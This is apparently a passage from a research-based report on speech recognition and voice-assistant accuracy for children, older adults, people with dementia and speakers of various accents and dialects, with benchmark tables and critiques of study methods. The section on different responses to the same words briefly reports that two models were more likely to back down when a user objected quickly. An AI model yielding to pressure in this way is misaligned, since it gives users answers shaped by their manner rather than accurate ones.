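Children's timing is also less regular than adults'. In 1999, Sungbok Lee, Alexandros Potamianos and Shrikanth Narayanan compared 436 children and teenagers with 56 adults. When younger children repeated something, the lengths of their sounds varied more between attempts, and this variation fell to adult levels only at around 12. Many children take until seven or eight to master sounds such as "r" and "th", so "rabbit" can come out as "wabbit". Children also apply regular grammar to irregular words, saying "goed" and "eated".

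### Older voices and illness

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Aging-related decline in the neuromotor control of speech production* that older adults tend to speak more slowly than younger ones, with less stable pitch and lower vowel formants. *Presbylarynx Revisited*, a review of how the larynx ages, reports that men's pitch generally rises in old age, while women's follows no single pattern. It also reports that measurements of people with and without voice problems overlap, so we can't tell from a recording alone whether someone's voice is ageing normally.

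Some changes in speech that people attribute to age come from illness or cognitive decline. In *Many Changes in Speech through Aging Are Actually a Consequence of Cognitive Changes*, only two measures of speech differed with age itself. One was the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which compares the regular part of a voice with its breathy or rough part. It averaged 13.0 dB in people under 70 and 11.3 dB in people over 85, which means the regular part was about 20 times as strong as the noise in the younger group and 13 times in the older one. The other was jitter, the variation in length between consecutive cycles of the vocal folds, but the study's figures and its conclusion are inconsistent about whether jitter rises or falls with age.

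A slightly breathier voice should cause a recogniser little trouble in a quiet room. Stroke, Parkinson's disease and dementia can change speech far more, and all three become more common with age.

### Why VoiceBench found little effect

Age had little effect on most models in VoiceBench, which used cloned voices of speakers aged 20 to 80. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues also reported that VITA's ratings fell on child speech. The journal version no longer mentions child voices in its method, so its finding applies only to adults.

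The test had one man and one woman per age group. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* gives a formula for the number of speakers that each group needs:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ².

Here δ is the gap researchers want to detect, σ is the standard deviation between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ set how often the test may report a false gap or miss a real one. With the usual settings, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.8. If speakers' word error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 35 speakers per group. With two speakers per group, a test would reliably detect only gaps of about 42 points or more.

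The same calculation applies to VoiceBench, which used ratings instead of error rates. If cloned voices vary as much as the five synthetic voices in Chen and colleagues' side experiment, the test would reliably detect a gap between two age groups only if it were at least about 0.3 points on the 5-point scale for the Whisper and Llama cascade, or about 0.8 for VITA. A steady decline across all the age groups would be easier to detect, so the results are evidence against a large effect of age with these cloned voices.

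Real speakers may be harder to understand than the cloned voices, which read fluent written requests without the restarts and searches for a word that are common in older people's speech. Cloning also copies the sound of a voice better than the speaker's habits. Tay and colleagues tested this with English child speech, using a text-to-speech program to produce the same sentences the children had said. Whisper's word error rate was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real recordings. The synthetic voices had roughly the right pitch, so most of the gap probably comes from the children's delivery, although recording quality may also have contributed.

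### Recognition of children

Speech recognisers' error rates on children's speech fall steeply with age. Singh and colleagues tested four recognisers on nearly 1,000 American children from kindergarten to grade 10 reading words and sentences aloud. The table shows the results for a small version of Whisper on children in the first six school years.

| Grade | Approximate age | Word error rate (%) | Inserted words (%) |
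|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5–6 | 84.6 | 47.4 |
| 1 | 6–7 | 37.5 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 7–8 | 28.0 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 8–9 | 23.1 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 9–10 | 17.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 10–11 | 18.7 | 2.7 |

More than half of Whisper's errors on kindergartners' speech are words it added. The error rate rises again to 30.3% in grade 6, although eleven-year-olds sound more like adults than younger children do. The older children mostly read single words, which gave Whisper no context.

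To separate such causes, Singh and colleagues used earlier research to diagram which factors influence which, then estimated the strength of each link. The number of words in the recording mattered most, followed by age. Pronunciation and background noise mattered less, and gender hardly at all. Rare words affected the children's pronunciation more than their age did. These estimates depend on the diagram being correct, but they suggest that short commands are a particular problem for children.

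Recording conditions can matter as much as age. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026), recognisers had word error rates of 5% to 24% on clean recordings of Dutch children and 70% to 111% on noisier recordings with more reading mistakes. In its review of earlier tests, *ChildVox* (2026) lists children's developing voices, their pronunciation and the way conversations with them unfold as causes of recognition errors.

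Recordings of children talking with adults give better evidence that children themselves are harder to recognize, because both speakers are in the same room. *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions* (2026) found much higher error rates for the children than for the adults in the same conversations. In the recordings that were autism assessments, children with more severe symptoms had higher error rates. Among children with similar symptoms, those up to eight and those older had about the same rates. Grouping children only by age would therefore hide the difference between those with milder and more severe symptoms.

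Even the best speech recognisers make many mistakes with children. Tay and colleagues tested seven systems on English child speech, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Pro, had a word error rate of 18.2%, although the test had only 300 clips. On Chinese children aged 3 to 5, character error rates ranged from 23% to 65%. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten equivalent wordings of the transcription instruction, its error rate on the Chinese children varied with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points, compared with under 1 point on English child speech.

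### Recognition of older adults

Across studies, recognisers do worse with children, but results for older adults conflict. In Patel, Hutiri and colleagues' *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), native Dutch speakers read aloud and talked to a machine. The table shows word error rates (%) for a small version of Whisper.

| Group | Speakers | Reading aloud | Talking to a machine |
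|---|---|---|---|
| Children, 6–13 | 71 | 40.3 | 54.5 |
| Teenagers, 12–18 | 63 | 25.5 | 40.6 |
| Adults over 65 | 68 | 34.1 | 50.9 |

Older adults did better than children but worse than teenagers. The order was the same for a recogniser trained only on Dutch adults. For all three groups, Whisper's error rate was 14 to 17 points higher when people talked to a machine than when they read aloud, so a test on read speech would make a voice assistant seem much more accurate than it is.

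*GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on unscripted YouTube speech, with about 10 hours for each age group in each language. The table shows word error rates (%) for English and character error rates (%) for Chinese.

| System | Children, English | Older adults, English | Children, Chinese | Older adults, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 18.3 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
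| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 19.9 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 21.2 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.1 | 19.7 | 31.2 | 26.0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 27.8 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 35.9 | 36.9 | 33.6 | 36.0 |

In *GigaSpeechBench*'s English results, 13 of the 14 systems with results made more errors on children's speech than on older adults' speech. In Chinese, the best systems did about equally well on both. The benchmark has no matching recordings of middle-aged people, so we can't tell how much of the older adults' error rate comes from age and how much from the difficulty of YouTube videos.

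The choice of recordings can greatly change the measured error rate. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 16.7% on these older English speakers from YouTube, who talked freely, but only 0.2% on the "older adults" in Tay and colleagues' test, who were 50 or over and read short sentences.

A cutoff such as 65 can also hide differences among older people. *WildElder* (2025), a study of Chinese speech, found that error rates were fairly stable between ages 70 and 85, clearly higher after that, and highest at 90 to 95. The character error rate was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. A test with mostly women in their seventies could therefore miss high error rates for men in their nineties.

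*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* suggests comparing middle-aged groups as a check on results about age. Voices change little during middle age, so a large difference in performance between, say, people in their thirties and forties probably has a cause other than age. That cause may also affect the study's results for older people.

Few studies measure how well models answer real older speakers, as opposed to how well they transcribe them. *RealTalk-CN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested speech-language models on Chinese conversations about tasks such as booking travel, and examined age among other speaker characteristics. But the volunteers were aged 18 to 50, so the test doesn't measure how well the models serve older people.

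### Cognitive impairment

Dementia can make speech much harder to recognize. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested the small and medium versions of Whisper on recordings of 83 older Americans, each reading the same 29 commands to Amazon's Alexa. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild impairment and 25 had dementia.

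The average word error rate was about 12% for people with normal cognition, 14% for those with mild impairment and 32% for those with dementia. The difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant. After accounting for cognitive status, the analysis found no detectable effect of age. However, most of the speakers were in their seventies, so the study provides little evidence about the very old.

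These results show how illness can look like an effect of age. Suppose one in ten people in a group of older speakers has dementia and the rest have normal cognition. With these error rates, the group's average would be 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 32 = 14%. The 2-point increase over the rate for normal cognition would come entirely from the speakers with dementia.

The gap between people with dementia and people with normal cognition depended heavily on the recogniser. In the study's statistical model, people with dementia had an error rate about 22 points higher with small Whisper, but only about 6 points higher with medium Whisper. Larger versions might narrow the gap further, but the study didn't test them.

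The recogniser made far more errors on device commands, such as "Alexa, play jazz", when the speaker had dementia, but about the same number as for other speakers on reminders. Length may be part of the reason. One wrong word is a third of "Alexa, play jazz" but only a tenth of a ten-word reminder, and a longer sentence gives the recogniser more context.

Cohn and colleagues then tested which features of the voice predicted errors. People with dementia spoke more slowly, about 1.5 dB more quietly and about 2 semitones lower. They also had more shimmer, which is variation in strength from one cycle of the vocal folds to the next. Three features predicted more errors in both versions of Whisper:

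- more shimmer
- lower intensity
- a smaller share of the recording spent in silence

The last of these is surprising because dementia usually makes people pause more. The researchers suggest that speakers with dementia may have left too short a gap between "Alexa" and the command.

These three features explain only a small part of the problem. A change of one standard deviation in any one was associated with a change of only 1 or 2 points in word error rate. A speaker one standard deviation worse on all three would have an error rate about 4 points higher, while the average gap for dementia was 14 points after adjusting for other factors. The features may also partly stand in for things the study didn't measure, such as slurred consonants. Making a quiet speaker's recording louder would therefore probably fix little of the gap.

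The study probably understates the difficulty that people with dementia have in daily life. Participants read prepared sentences, so they didn't have to find the right words. The researchers left out people with severe impairment. Some participants also had trouble saying the wake word that makes Alexa start listening. In a live conversation, an assistant may also mistake a long pause for the end of the speaker's turn.

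### Why there is so little data

Recordings of young children are scarce. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) used the Kids Voice Assistant corpus, which has only 28 children aged 5 to 10. Singh and colleagues used a larger collection of American pupils talking to a science tutor. It has 470 hours of speech, compared with the 680,000 hours of audio used to train the original Whisper, and covers only grades 3 to 5, so it leaves out the younger children whom speech recognisers understand worst.

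Young children are difficult to record for research. Many can't read prompts, they tire quickly, and someone has to write down exactly what they said, including half-finished words. Researchers also need permission from parents and often from schools.

Privacy law also limits the collection of children's speech. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information. Since 2013, this has included recordings of a child's voice. The regulator makes an exception when a service uses the recording only to carry out a spoken request and then deletes it. A company can therefore answer a child's request without a parent's consent, but needs consent to keep the recording to train a better recogniser.

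Protecting children's privacy can conflict with improving speech recognition for them. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. According to the government, the recordings were valuable to Amazon because children speak differently from adults, and the data could help Alexa learn to understand children. Parents have good reasons for not wanting a company to keep recordings of their child, but when few agree to it, the recogniser stays worse for all children.

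The main obstacles to recording very old people are finding speakers and getting consent. There are few people over 90, many of them are ill or hard of hearing, and those with dementia may not be able to give informed consent. Speech collections also often leave out older people. The recordings of Dutch adults that Patel and colleagues used cover ages 18 to 65. Tay and colleagues tested children and older adults only in English and Chinese because good recordings were too scarce in Japanese and Korean.

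### When a seven-year-old uses an adult product

Suppose a seven-year-old asks a general voice assistant, "My dog eated a raisin. Do he need the vet?" Raisins can poison dogs, so the answer matters. At the table's error rates for grades 1 and 2, the small Whisper model would get about three of the ten words wrong. A larger recogniser should do better.

Of the ways children's speech differs from adults', grammar is probably the smallest problem for the models. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o add mistakes to VoiceBench's requests, which an adult synthetic voice then read aloud. Grammar errors lowered the models' average rating by 2.7%, wrong words that the speaker then corrected lowered it by 12.6%, and mispronunciations lowered it by 20.3%. A language model can easily understand "eated" in a transcript, but if a child reporting a poisoning says "waisin" for "raisin" and the recogniser writes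 "basin", the transcript no longer names the poison.

A child's voice and wording can also combine to cause an error. A recogniser predicts "ate" after "my dog", so it may transcribe a child's "eated" as "heated". This mistake might not happen if an adult said "eated" clearly or if a child said "ate".

A developer can separate the causes by testing three versions of each question: the child's recording, an adult reading the child's exact words, and an adult asking the question in adult wording. If the model answers 70%, 86% and 90% correctly, the child's voice and delivery account for 16 of the 20 lost points and the wording for 4. Errors like "heated" count as voice errors here because they disappear when the adult reads the child's words. A fourth version, in which the child repeats the adult wording, would show how many of these errors there are, though children may speak less naturally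 when they repeat a sentence.

None of these versions shows whether the answer suits a child. The vet will ask how much the dog weighs and how many raisins it ate, which a seven-year-old may not know. The most useful reply might be to tell the child to fetch an adult straight away. To choose that reply, the model has to recognize that it is talking to a child, but *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) found that speech models are worse at judging a speaker's age than their gender.

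## Accent and dialect

Everyone has an accent, and most adults keep theirs for life, whereas children who say "waisin" for "raisin" usually grow out of it. An accent becomes a problem for a speech model when few of its training recordings have that accent.

### What an accent changes

Accents usually differ most in their vowels. Speakers with different accents put the tongue, jaw and lips in different positions for the same word. New Zealanders say "desk" with the tongue higher than Americans do, which lowers the first formant. The table compares average values for American men with plausible values for a New Zealand man.

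| Word | First formant | Second formant |
|---|---|---|
| American "disk" | 390 Hz | 1,990 Hz |
| American "desk" | 530 Hz | 1,840 Hz |
| New Zealand "desk" | 400 Hz | 2,000 Hz |

In Whisper's spectrogram, the first formant of a New Zealander's vowel in "desk" is about three rows away from an American's in "desk" and less than one row away from an American's in "disk". If a New Zealander asks how to get rid of an old desk, a model trained mostly on American speech could mistake the word for "disk" and explain how to erase one.

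New Zealanders don't confuse "desk" and "disk", because their vowels in both words have moved, the one in "disk" toward the first vowel of "about". The two vowels are still distinct, but the boundary between them is in a different place. A single correction would undo the effect of pitch-shifting software, which moves every formant by the same factor, but it can't undo an accent, because some vowels move a lot and others hardly at all.

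In some accents, two different words sound the same. In much of the American South, "pen" and "pin" sound alike, so a listener can tell them apart only from context. A speech recogniser has the same problem, and a short request may provide little context.

Accents also differ in their consonants. When an American says "pin", a puff of air after the "p" delays the vowel by around 60 milliseconds, or three of Whisper's encoder positions. Many Indian speakers of English leave out the puff, so the vowel starts almost at once, as in an American "bin". Some Filipino speakers use "p" for "f", which can make "coffee" sound like "copy".

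Accents also differ in rhythm and stress. British and American speakers shorten most unstressed syllables, while many Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean speakers give syllables more equal length. Some Indian speakers stress the first syllable of "develop". Most English nouns and verbs start with a stressed syllable, and listeners use this to work out where words begin, so unexpected stress can make them hear word boundaries in the wrong places.

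### Regional accents, second-language accents and dialects

People with a regional accent learned the language as children from others who speak the same way, so their pronunciation follows regular patterns that a model can learn from enough recordings. Second-language speakers carry over habits from their first language. Spanish has one vowel where English has the two in "ship" and "sheep", so a Spanish speaker may pronounce those words alike. Second-language accents vary more from person to person, because they also depend on when and how well someone learned the language.

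A dialect has its own words and grammar as well as its own pronunciation. In African American English, "She happy" means "She is happy", and "He be working" means that he usually works, not that he is working now. Even if a recogniser transcribed "He be working" perfectly, the language model could still misinterpret it.

These categories overlap. Many Indians learn English at school after another language, but Indian English also has stable patterns of its own, and some families speak it at home. "Chinese dialect" covers Sichuanese, which is a variety of Mandarin, as well as Cantonese and Shanghainese, which Mandarin speakers generally can't understand. Race is also a poor substitute for dialect, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English, or speak it only in some settings.

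### How people cope with unfamiliar accents

People can understand an accented speaker perfectly and still have to work harder to do so. In 1995, the linguists Murray Munro and Tracey Derwing asked native English speakers to write down sentences spoken by people whose first language was Mandarin. The listeners wrote many sentences down entirely correctly, including some they rated as heavily accented. In a related experiment, listeners took longer to decide whether a statement was true when the speaker had a Mandarin accent.

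Much of this difficulty fades quickly. In *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech*, Constance Clarke and Merrill Garrett found that listeners at first responded more slowly to Spanish-accented English than to native speech, but this delay shrank within a minute. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort*, listeners understood more with less effort over time, and improved fastest over the first ten trials. They improved about as much with a native accent, so part of the gain probably came from getting used to the task.

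In 2008, Ann Bradlow and Tessa Bent tested whether this learning carries over to new speakers. They trained American listeners on English sentences read by native speakers of Chinese. Listeners who trained with several speakers then understood a new Chinese-accented speaker about as well as listeners who had trained with that person. Listeners who had trained with only one other speaker did not get this benefit. Training with Chinese accents also didn't help with a Slovak accent, so the listeners had learned something specific to Chinese-accented English.

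People seem to adapt to a speaker's pronunciation by using words they already know. Cutler, Burchfield and Antoniou (2023), in *The Language-Specificity of Phonetic Adaptation to Talkers*, replaced the "f" or the "s" in some words with a sound halfway between the two. Listeners who heard this sound in place of "f" in real words later counted more in-between sounds as "f". Mandarin and English speakers both did this in their native language. Mandarin speakers did not do it in English, although they recognized the English words well, so even people don't always adapt in a second language.

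A recogniser can also use known words to interpret an odd sound, but only within the audio it is processing, and it normally keeps no memory of the speaker for the next recording. An end-to-end model that keeps earlier audio in the conversation could in principle adapt as people do. However, *PolySpeech-100* tested four such models on Chinese dialects and found that hearing three spoken examples with answers before each question didn't improve their accuracy. Three models lost less than a point and Step-Audio-2 lost 8.6 points.

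### The 2020 study of Black and white speakers

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched more than 2,000 clips from each group by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems showed a gap. The systems got at least half the words wrong in 23% of the clips of Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of the clips of white speakers.

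The researchers then compared error rates on identical short phrases spoken by people in both groups. The rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so differences in wording couldn't explain the gap. This suggested that the gap came from the part of each system that interprets sounds. Error rates were also higher for people who used more features of African American English.

The study's recordings of Black and white speakers came from different collections, which weakens the comparison. The Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, DC and New York State, and the white speakers in California. In 2024, Changye Li, Trevor Cohen and Serguei Pakhomov argued that differences between recording sites can look like differences between speakers. Comparing identical phrases doesn't solve this, because the microphones and rooms still differ.

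The five systems are now out of date, but newer ones still show the gap. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested four recognisers, including Whisper and two from Amazon, on conversations between nurses and patients at home. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved* (2026), the largest differences were in emotional and social language, which nurses use to judge how a patient is doing.

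Transcription has become much more accurate for everyone since 2020, but not necessarily more equal across accents. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* cites a 2026 evaluation by Metzger and colleagues, which tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of English speech. The accuracy gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink over that period.

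### Tracing errors to particular sounds

To improve recognition, developers need to know which features of an accent cause errors. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, looked for these features in English from the US Pacific Northwest. They used recordings of 16 people from the region, four from each of four ethnic groups, reading "write ___ today" with a different word in the gap each time. This removes differences in wording and most differences in recording. The table shows word error rates (%) for the 2022 versions of four commercial systems.

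| System | African American | White | Mexican American | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Apple | 24 | 14 | 24 | 24 |
| Google | 26 | 16 | 21 | 23 |
| IBM | 21 | 21 | 35 | 23 |
| Average | 20 | 15 | 23 | 21 |

The choice of recogniser affected the number of errors more than the speaker's race did. Amazon's recogniser made fewer errors with the African American speakers than any of the other three made with the white speakers.

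Scott and colleagues annotated 11 pronunciation features and checked which ones coincided with errors. The systems wrote "cot" for "caught", "neck" for "next" and "tess" for "test". Many people in the Pacific Northwest pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and the researchers suggest that recognisers trained mostly on such speech do badly with people who pronounce them differently.

Each example is convincing, but together they explain little of the gap between the groups. With Apple's system, the three features that Scott and colleagues counted coincided with 13 of the 1,854 errors for African American speakers and 10 of the 1,218 errors for white speakers. The gap is 636 errors, so these features could account for only a handful. Other features may explain more of the gap, but the study doesn't report counts for them.

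The researchers also compared the sounds each person had made with the usual pronunciation of the words in the transcript. Measured this way, the error rate was 42 to 54% lower, which they take as evidence that the errors come from how the systems interpret sounds. But when recognisers get a word wrong, they usually replace it with one that sounds similar, whatever the speaker's accent, so we would expect a large drop for every group.

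The dropped "t" in "next" and "test" is an example of consonant cluster reduction, in which a speaker leaves out one of a group of consonants at the end of a word. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) gives the example of "cold" pronounced as "coal", and cites earlier work that found this to be the feature that most often causes recognition errors in African American English. Speakers of Appalachian English, spoken in the mountains of the eastern United States, also drop these consonants, mostly when the next word starts with a consonant. Most other English speakers sometimes drop them too.

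If a speaker drops the final "t" in "missed", "I missed my tablets" sounds like "I miss my tablets" and the past tense is lost. A language model would probably still work out what happened, but a medical record that stores the transcript would contain the wrong tense.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions* compared dropped consonants with a feature of grammar, the missing "is" or "are" in sentences like "She happy". It tested five recognition models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers. The missing verb raised the word error rate of the whole utterance more than a dropped consonant did, which mostly affected the word it belonged to. When both occurred together, their effects added up without making each other worse, although the study couldn't rule out a moderate interaction.

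Some errors around a missing verb may not matter for a voice assistant. If a recogniser writes "She's happy" for "She happy", the transcript is wrong but keeps the meaning. Other errors change the meaning. In 2020, Joshua Martin and Kevin Tang found that two recognisers made more mistakes on the "be" that marks a habit, and on the words around it. For example, a recogniser could write "became" for "be comin'".

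Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but they didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. This suggests that developers need recordings that contain the feature, as well as more data. Even that may not be enough, since a recogniser for Irish that Liam Lonergan and colleagues trained in 2023 on equal amounts of each dialect still worked better for some dialects than others.

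### Accents and voice assistants

On VoiceBench's human recordings of factual questions, results for Australian, British and American accents were similar, but every model did worse with Indian and Philippine accents. Mini-Omni had the lowest scores, and VITA's scores differed most between accents.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the losses were smaller with synthetic accents because text-to-speech programs produce milder accents, closer to standard English. The real recordings also differ in microphones and background noise, and each accent has only a few speakers, so some of the larger loss on them may not be due to pronunciation.

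*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on customer service calls, which last several minutes and are harder than answering a single question. A language model played the customer, a text-to-speech program spoke its lines, and the agent had to handle requests such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address. The task counted as a success if the store's database ended up correct and the agent gave the customer the right information.

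Ray and colleagues tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 114 retail tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with clear American voices, with one difficulty at a time, and with all three together.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American voices | 45 | 71 | 48 | 55 |
| Varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 | 44 |
| Background noise | 40 | 67 | 46 | 51 |
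| Interruptions and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 | 47 |
| All three | 30 | 45 | 39 | 38 |

Accents had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely between companies. xAI's agent succeeded more than a third less often, while Google's succeeded almost as often as before.

With only 114 tasks, chance alone can shift a score by several points. The researchers ran the clear and combined conditions twice, and the top score with clear voices fell from 71% to 68% when they pooled both runs, so the second run must have been near 65%. Google's 1-point loss is therefore indistinguishable from zero, OpenAI's 11-point loss is uncertain, and xAI's 18-point loss is probably real. But 18 points may be an overestimate, because xAI's agent completed more tasks with accents, noise and interruptions combined than with accents alone, and noise and interruptions are unlikely to make accents easier to understand.

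The accent condition also changed more than accent. It used five synthetic characters: a Bengali man, a Chinese woman, a Senegalese man, an Indian woman and an American woman in her eighties. The instructions for the Bengali man's voice specified slow speech that sounded far away. The Chinese woman spoke fast, and two others were in a hurry. Ray and colleagues describe the accent results as "indicative rather than definitive" and don't give separate results for each character.

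The agents often failed before they reached the customer's problem. In the 91 failed conversations that reviewers examined, the most common obstacle was confirming the customer's identity, because agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the customer spelled them out. An agent that gets each letter right 98% of the time would get a whole ten-letter name right 82% of the time. At 95% per letter, this falls to 60%. A small increase in errors per letter can therefore block many more calls. Accents also affect how people say the names of letters. For example, a French speaker may say "I" like the English "E".

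These agents date from the winter of 2025–26, so newer ones may do better. A model can also give lower-rated answers to accented questions that it transcribes correctly.

### Do cascades or end-to-end models handle dialects better?

Test results conflict on whether cascades or end-to-end models work better for speakers with unfamiliar accents. In VoiceBench, the cascade of Whisper and Llama was the most robust to accents, ahead of every open end-to-end model. But those end-to-end models date from 2024, and most were far behind the cascade even with American speakers. On the factual questions in an American accent, for example, DiVA got 57% right and the cascade got 70%. On the same questions, OpenAI's end-to-end GPT-4o-Audio got 75.5% right, and a cascade of Whisper and GPT-4o got 75.8%.

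Billa compared end-to-end models and cascades more fairly by using the same language model in both. Some end-to-end models did slightly better than their cascades in quiet conditions but up to 7.6% worse when the noise was as strong as the speech. These results don't show how well the models handle dialects, since a model can handle noise badly and dialects well.

*PolySpeech-100* found that end-to-end models did better than cascades on Chinese dialects. It used a language model to rewrite standard Chinese passages and questions in the vocabulary of 19 regional varieties, and a text-to-speech program to read them in the matching accents. Qwen2.5-Omni, an end-to-end model, answered 78.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for a cascade of Whisper and the language model Qwen2.5.

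*PolySpeech-100* argues that this happens because a transcript loses tone, stress and other features of dialect speech that an end-to-end model can use. This difference in design could be the cause, but several other explanations are possible.

Whisper's training data may have included too little Chinese dialect speech. *PolySpeech-100* also tested cascades with Qwen3-ASR, a newer recogniser that Alibaba trained on many Chinese dialects. The systems in the table all use language models from the Qwen2.5 family, so the differences between them should come mostly from how they process speech. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 25%.

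| Variety | Qwen2.5-Omni (end-to-end) | Qwen3-ASR and Qwen2.5 | Whisper and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mandarin | 87.4 | 86.6 | 81.5 |
| Northeastern Mandarin | 88.3 | 84.3 | 90.5 |
| Sichuanese | 82.3 | 71.5 | 59.4 |
| Cantonese | 77.3 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| Shanghainese | 66.4 | 54.5 | 29.8 |
| Minnan | 37.0 | 52.8 | 44.9 |
| Average of 19 regional varieties | 78.6 | 72.4 | 62.6 |

Changing only the recogniser closes about 60% of the gap between the Whisper cascade and Qwen2.5-Omni. With a newer language model, Qwen3, the Qwen3-ASR cascade reaches 73.9%, leaving a gap of less than 5 points.

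Results for individual varieties also point to training. Whisper large-v3 has a separate setting for Cantonese but none for Shanghainese. The Whisper cascade beats Qwen2.5-Omni on Cantonese but does little better than guessing on Shanghainese. Cantonese has at least six tones, so if transcripts lost information that dialect speakers depend on, we would expect cascades to do badly on it too.

The main example of a cascade failing in *PolySpeech-100* is a Cantonese question. The recogniser transcribed a word for "Eskimo" as meaningless characters that sound similar. It used different characters in the passage and the answer option, so the language model couldn't match the two and chose "Norwegians". This is an ordinary recognition error, like "Hanuman Patal Vijay" becoming "Honourable Peter Vijay", and it doesn't show that the transcript lost tone or stress.

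The Arabic results are further evidence that training matters. On five regional varieties of Arabic, the Whisper and Qwen2.5 cascade averaged 62.1%, and the best open end-to-end model averaged 52.1%. The cascade did better even though transcripts lose the same kinds of information in Arabic as in Chinese. *PolySpeech-100* suggests that the end-to-end models did worse because they were trained on too little Arabic speech.

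**The language model.** Cascades can differ from each other as much as they differ from end-to-end models. Replacing Qwen2.5 with Llama 3.1 lowers the Whisper cascade's score on the Chinese dialects from 62.6% to 46.9%. The same combination of Whisper and Llama was the most robust to accents in VoiceBench. A comparison between designs therefore means little unless both use similar language models.

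*PolySpeech-100* rewrote the text of its dialect questions, so they test unfamiliar words as well as unfamiliar sounds. A recogniser that learned mostly from standard Chinese may replace a dialect word with a similar-sounding standard one. An end-to-end model might avoid this mistake, or it might also fail to recognise the word. *PolySpeech-100* doesn't compare the same dialect voice reading the original and the rewritten text, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from vocabulary.

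**Synthetic dialect speech.** Alibaba made CosyVoice 3, which generated the dialect speech, as well as Qwen2.5-Omni and Fun-Audio-Chat, the two best open end-to-end models on these dialects. If Alibaba trained those models on similar synthetic speech, they would have an advantage that wouldn't help real speakers. But Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio scored 76.0%, so this can't fully explain the end-to-end models' scores. The quality checks may even have favoured cascades, because the researchers removed or remade clips that speech recognisers, including Whisper, transcribed badly.

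The researchers also compared the models' scores on synthetic speech with their scores on 300 human recordings in five dialects, and found a correlation of 0.83. This is weaker support for the synthetic results than it seems, because the correlation would be high even if synthetic speech changed the order of the good systems. Scores on the synthetic dialects ranged from below 20% to above 80%, and a model that can barely do the task will score low on both kinds of recording. Also, with about 60 human recordings per dialect, the standard error of a score near 80% is about 5 points, as large as the remaining gap between Qwen2.5-Omni and the best cascade.

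Most of the evidence therefore suggests that training on a dialect matters more than model design. An end-to-end model may still have a small advantage when both designs are trained on the same dialect recordings, but none of these studies tested that.

For some dialects, no current design works well. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average accuracy of any system on the Chinese dialects, at 83.5%. It answered 94.8% of the Cantonese questions correctly, but only 63.8% in Shanghainese and 55.3% in Minnan. Minnan is a group of varieties with tens of millions of speakers in southern China, Taiwan and Southeast Asia.

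## Different responses to the same words

Gemini 3 Flash got only 55% of the Minnan questions right, most likely because it often couldn't make out what the speaker said. But even when a model gets every word right, it can respond differently because of the speaker's voice. It might give one speaker a vaguer answer, suggest different hobbies, or score a job interview lower. Two models were slightly more likely to back down when a user spoke quickly while objecting, which may be a small example of this.

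### Telling the two problems apart

Suppose two people ask an assistant, "Can my landlord raise the rent?" One gets an explanation of notice periods and advice to check the lease. The other gets "It depends on your situation." To find out why, a researcher can first record both people saying exactly the same words, which rules out wording as the cause, and then have the model transcribe both recordings. If one transcript reads "raise the rent" and the other "race the rent," the vague answer probably comes from misheard words.

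If both transcripts are correct, misunderstanding is less likely but still possible, because transcribing a question is easier than answering it. When VoiceBench's instructions were spoken instead of typed, DiVA's performance dropped far more than that of the cascade with the same Whisper encoder. An unfamiliar accent could make a spoken question even harder to answer without causing transcription errors. The model would then answer vaguely because it had processed the question badly, rather than because it associates the accent with a certain kind of person.

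The two causes look the same to the person asking, but the difference matters to a developer because more training recordings in the accent should help with the first and may do nothing for the second.

### When models grade speakers

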